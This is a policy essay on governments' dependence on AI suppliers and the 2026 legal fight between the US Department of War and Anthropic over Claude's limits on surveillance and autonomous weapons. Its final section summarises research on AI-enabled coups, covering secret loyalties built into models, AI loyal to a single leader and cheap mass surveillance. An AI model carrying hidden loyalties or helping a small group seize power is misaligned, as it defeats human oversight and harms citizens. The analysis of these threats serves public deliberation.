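This gives the EU influence over how companies test and document their models, but it would have been nearly useless in June, because Anthropic wanted to serve its European customers and the US government was stopping it. The EU could have threatened to ban American models, but a ban would have made its own shortage worse. To pressure Washington, it would have had to threaten to restrict other American sales to Europe.

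### Is access enough?

If a government mainly wants economic growth, renting AI may be enough. It can train its engineers and adapt its hospitals and factories to AI with the money it would have spent on building frontier models.

Buying AI from another country can also reduce a government's freedom of action. Suppose a country pays $2 billion a year for foreign AI that adds $50 billion to its economy. The supplier's country could cut off access, which would cost the buyer $50 billion a year and the supplier $2 billion in sales. The more the buyer gains for each dollar it spends, the more damage the supplier's country can do for each dollar of sales lost. If the buyer could switch to an open-weight model that provided 80 per cent of the benefit, its loss would fall to $10 billion. A fallback can therefore restore considerable freedom even if nobody normally uses it.

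A cutoff can also leave a government worse off than before it adopted the AI. A tax office that has used AI for five years may no longer have the staff or procedures to work without it. The office could test this by switching off the foreign model for a day and seeing which work stops.

Military dependence is more serious because losing access could disrupt an operation immediately. A government can stockpile fuel and ammunition before a war, but not cloud access. On the first day of an operation that its supplier opposed, it might lose the AI that planned its supplies or directed its drones. At Suez, by contrast, American financial pressure took about a week to bring Britain to a ceasefire.

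A country that builds another country's AI into its army and public services would need the supplier's consent every day, so even a minor trade dispute could give the supplier a reason to withhold it. Many countries have lived comfortably under another country's nuclear protection, which deters attackers without anyone needing daily permission to use it. Germany and Japan have no nuclear weapons and have relied on American protection for decades while becoming very rich, and the United States has never had to use nuclear weapons to defend them.

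## Can a government leave such a capability in private hands?

The US government also relies on outside suppliers for its AI, but they are American companies subject to American law. Thompson expects the government to come to find even this dependence intolerable if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons. The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic is the first real test of his prediction.

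### From contract to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the economics podcast EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration accepted limits on Claude's classified use in 2024. The Trump administration renewed them in 2025. The limits barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets without human intervention.

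In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail. Amodei told the Department that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also objected that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

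In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract must allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions on use.

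Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. That would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude. Thompson noted in Stratechery, however, that Hegseth seemed to lack the legal power to go that far. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work the same evening.

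Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the draft contract. They did not reach agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. Section 3252, part of the law on military procurement, concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

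In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures she was reviewing, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had broken Section 3252. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The Department had claimed that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but backed away from this claim because Anthropic cannot access a model once it runs on the Department's systems. Lin accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, but not that it could forbid its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

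On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motives. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

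Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism. The majority in Washington found "no causal connection" between the criticism and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. The negotiations clearly mattered, but Lin's finding seems better supported, because Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

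The split leaves Anthropic partly excluded. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the restrictions on defence work under the 2018 law remain in force, while Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing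 because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 4 December.

The government obeyed Lin's temporary order for more than five months, although she commands no troops and the government insisted that national security was at stake. Thompson's view that law depends on force is therefore less convincing inside a state than between states. Federal officials usually obey judges because the rest of the government expects them to.

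### Is a refusal to sell a claim to rule?

A supplier that rejects a customer's terms leaves the customer free to buy elsewhere. This weakens Thompson's description of Anthropic as seeking independence from American control, and Hegseth's accusation that it was trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Department's systems. Lin also found that Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits.

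Some of the evidence favours Thompson. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only leading model available for classified work, so the Department could not replace it immediately. Michael also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could call the company to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If a commander had to make such a call during an attack, the company would have a real say in the operation. The America First Policy Institute, which sided with the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

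That gives the military good reason to use several suppliers and reject contracts it dislikes, but little reason to treat the supplier as a rival government. Lockheed Martin could also disrupt American operations by refusing to service its fighter aircraft, and people don't take that as evidence that it wants to govern.

The designation fits poorly with the nuclear comparison. If a private company had built an atomic bomb, the government would seize it or stop the company from making another, rather than refuse to buy it. The designation took Claude away from the military and left Anthropic free to train better models. Only using the Defense Production Act would have given the government more of the capability, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use it. By April other officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, and news reports that Lin cites said the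 National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

Today's models don't meet Thompson's condition either, since he concedes that they don't rival the US military. A company with several close competitors can't withhold much from a government, because a refusal delays the government by at most the company's lead of a few months. Thompson's argument would apply much better to a company with a large and lasting lead, which no AI developer has yet shown.

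Thompson expects governments to act before a company becomes that strong. His prediction is hard to test, because any mild response can be taken to mean that the dangerous moment has not arrived. So far neither of his two options has happened. Anthropic has kept its limits and Amodei has kept his job, while the government has both punished the company and worked with it.

Earlier refusals ended less dramatically, with the government using money and contracts to manage the problem. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2022 it gave Google a share of a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Also in 2022, Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract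 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine.

Thompson's argument, as a prediction, can help Amodei judge what is prudent, but justifying what the government did would take a separate argument about who ought to decide.

### Elected control and the monopoly of force

Palmer Luckey makes such an argument in a post that Thompson quotes. He objects that words like "autonomous" and "defensive" have no clear limits, so a company that insists on them would end up deciding the hard cases. For example, someone has to decide whether it is defensive to station aircraft carriers off the coast of a country that considers them a threat. Luckey wants elected leaders to make that decision because voters can remove them but not a chief executive.

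This argument is persuasive about weapons, but "any lawful use" does not give the decision to all elected leaders, because, as Ball points out, the administration in effect decides what is lawful until a court stops it. Congress has not decided how far the government may use AI to analyse the personal data it buys, so such analysis is "lawful" mostly because nobody has forbidden it yet. Officials of two elected administrations had also accepted Anthropic's limits, and Congress wrote the law that, according to Lin, Hegseth broke. It would be more democratic for Congress to legislate on both uses. A company would then have much less reason to write its own rules, and the Department less reason to fear them.

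Noah Smith bases his case on the state's monopoly on force. He writes in Noahpinion that Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working cannon, let alone a nuclear bomb, because a state can no longer make or enforce laws if a private army can defeat it. If Anthropic alone controlled a superintelligence, he argues, its CEO, Dario Amodei, would be "Emperor of Earth", and if several companies each had one, their heads would rule as warlords. Smith dislikes how the administration behaved and counts Amodei as a friend, but he sees no option besides submitting to the state or trying to overthrow it.

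A state can keep its monopoly of force without making its own weapons, because the monopoly concerns who may use violence. Private companies build American warships and Trident missiles. AI differs from a missile in that an AI company runs its best model every day and can assign it any task, whereas Lockheed Martin doesn't use Tridents in its own business. Smith is therefore right that merely possessing a powerful enough system could become a problem.

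But every developer would pose this problem. OpenAI accepted the Department's terms, and that did not make its models less powerful. A company with a superintelligence could sign any contract about surveillance and still be able to overthrow the government. Smith's argument supports general rules for frontier AI and gives little support to punishing one company over two clauses. He seems to agree, since he spends the second half of his essay asking why the United States does not regulate AI agents as weapons. He suspects it will not do so until somebody has used one in a terrible attack.

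### Property and trust

Ball concedes more to the Department than many of Anthropic's defenders do. He thinks the military probably should not accept policy limits from a supplier, and that it could have cancelled the contract and explained why. He objects to the punishment because the government was telling every business to accept its terms or face destruction. In his view, property the government can take away over a contract dispute is hardly private. He also finds the demand for "all lawful use" odd, since a contract to buy a missile contains no such phrase.

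According to an estimate Lin recorded, Anthropic would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department if the measures came back into force. Its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Ball asks whether Microsoft would have become as successful if the Pentagon had banned Windows from all defence work in the early 1990s.

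He also worries about foreign customers. When he worked in government, he reassured foreign officials who thought American politics was too erratic by telling them they would be dealing with Microsoft, not Washington. That assurance is less convincing if Washington can force a company to do what it wants, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave foreign customers a reason to doubt it. Tighter control of AI companies at home may therefore reduce the influence that the United States gains from their sales abroad.

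The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud provider would be a supply-chain risk if it said it would cut off a government that did not pay its bills. According to Ball, OpenAI put weaker limits in its contract and relies more on technical safeguards, such as training a model to recognise and refuse domestic mass surveillance. The ruling may also leave OpenAI exposed, because Katsas described training a model to refuse as manipulation.

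The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, argues that AI companies gave the government an argument to use against them when they adopted the language of non-proliferation. If Amodei compares selling chips with selling nuclear weapons, officials can reasonably ask why a private company should hold the AI built with those chips. This explains the June export controls better than the March designation, which the Department defended in court mainly by saying that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

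### How the United States controlled the atom

The closest precedent for Thompson's scenario is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all fissile material in the United States, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion, the property of a new Atomic Energy Commission, and entitled previous owners to compensation. The Commission also owned nearly all the plants that produced this material. Information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person didn't work for a government.

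Congress put five civilians in charge of the Commission, with their appointments subject to the Senate's approval, and created a joint committee of both houses to supervise them. An earlier bill would have given the armed forces a large role, and many scientists campaigned against it.

Private organisations still did most of the work under contract, but they owned neither the material nor the bombs. Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, General Electric made plutonium at Hanford and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Even under this strict public ownership, companies could refuse to take part. DuPont had built and run Hanford during the war for a fee of one dollar, but it did not want to stay in the nuclear business and left in 1946. The government did not punish DuPont, and General Electric took its place.

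Congress later loosened the system. From 1954 companies could own reactors under licence, and from 1964 they could own nuclear fuel. Private firms could thus profit from the civilian technology, but the weapons remained government property.

Such a division would be much harder with AI, because the model that writes a company's software may be the same one that breaks into a network. In 1946 the government had also paid for almost everything it claimed, whereas investors paid for today's AI. If the government took the technology, the Constitution would require it to compensate them, and several of the companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Owning one model's weights would also achieve little if competitors had similar models. Large data centres are more like the plants at Oak Ridge, because they are expensive and easy to find. But a government that owned them all would have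 to supply computing to much of the economy or decide who went without it.

### Between a free market and nationalisation

Thompson's two options leave out most of the ways in which governments control dangerous industries.

| Form of control | What the executive can do | What the legislature decides | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Choose suppliers and negotiate terms | Budgets and procurement law | The right to refuse |
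| Voluntary accord | Persuade and embarrass | Nothing, unless it chooses to legislate | The right to leave |
| Reporting and audit law | Inspect records and seek fines | What firms must disclose | Decisions on what to build and sell |
| Licensing | Refuse or withdraw permission | The conditions for a licence | Ownership and profits |
| Compulsory orders | Put its own orders first | How far the power extends and when it expires | Ownership and payment, but less choice of customer |
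| Public ownership with private operators | Own the capability and direct its use | Who runs the public body | A fee and the right to leave |
| Full nationalisation | Run everything | Compensation, budgets and supervision | Compensation only |

A president cannot adopt the options further down this table at will. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress, and he gave the mills back. Public ownership of AI would probably require a law like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

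American policy in late 2026 still leaves advanced AI largely in private hands. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo.

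If the administration shared Thompson's premise, it would hardly settle for promises that the companies can abandon. Anthropic's signature is also awkward for the Department of War, which still classed the company as a national security risk when the president accepted its promises. But putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House increasingly sees AI as a security matter, and the government could make a voluntary arrangement compulsory after an accident.

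Some US states have passed binding laws. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Fines under these laws are at most a few million dollars, which is little for companies of this size, but the reports give legislators information they would otherwise lack. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so his administration has been trying to remove some binding rules while it negotiates voluntary ones.

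### A government that needs nobody's help

Nuclear weapons give a president very little power over Americans, since no president could use one to arrest opponents, break a strike or close Congress. Letting the executive alone hold them was therefore fairly safe for American democracy. Giving the executive exclusive control of AI would be much more dangerous, because a government could use AI against its own citizens as easily as against a foreign enemy.

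In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought explain how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. Someone who wants to take over a country has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI could do their work, that protection would disappear. Davidson and his colleagues identify three main dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The group could come from a company or the government, and a head of state who already commands the armed forces would need the least additional help.

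Much of a citizen's protection from surveillance depends on the cost of labour. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to combine one person's purchased location, browsing and financial records. Profiling 250 million American adults would take 2.5 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 1.25 million analysts, which is more than any agency could hire. If AI could produce each profile for a dollar, the project would cost $250 million, a small part of the intelligence budget, and much of the work might be legal.

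Anthropic's two limits happen to concern watching citizens and firing weapons, the two kinds of work where human cooperation matters most. This makes them more than a supplier's preference, but a company is poorly placed to protect the constitution. It can change its policy or its chief executive, or give in when a contract is large enough, and it could itself be planning to seize power.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want to spread control widely. They recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that no single person control enough military AI to carry out a coup. Their advice conflicts with any plan to put the best AI into one secret government project, even if that project would better protect the model weights from foreign spies. Congress and the courts would also need capable AI of their own, because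 a committee with a few dozen staff could not check what a million government AI agents were doing.
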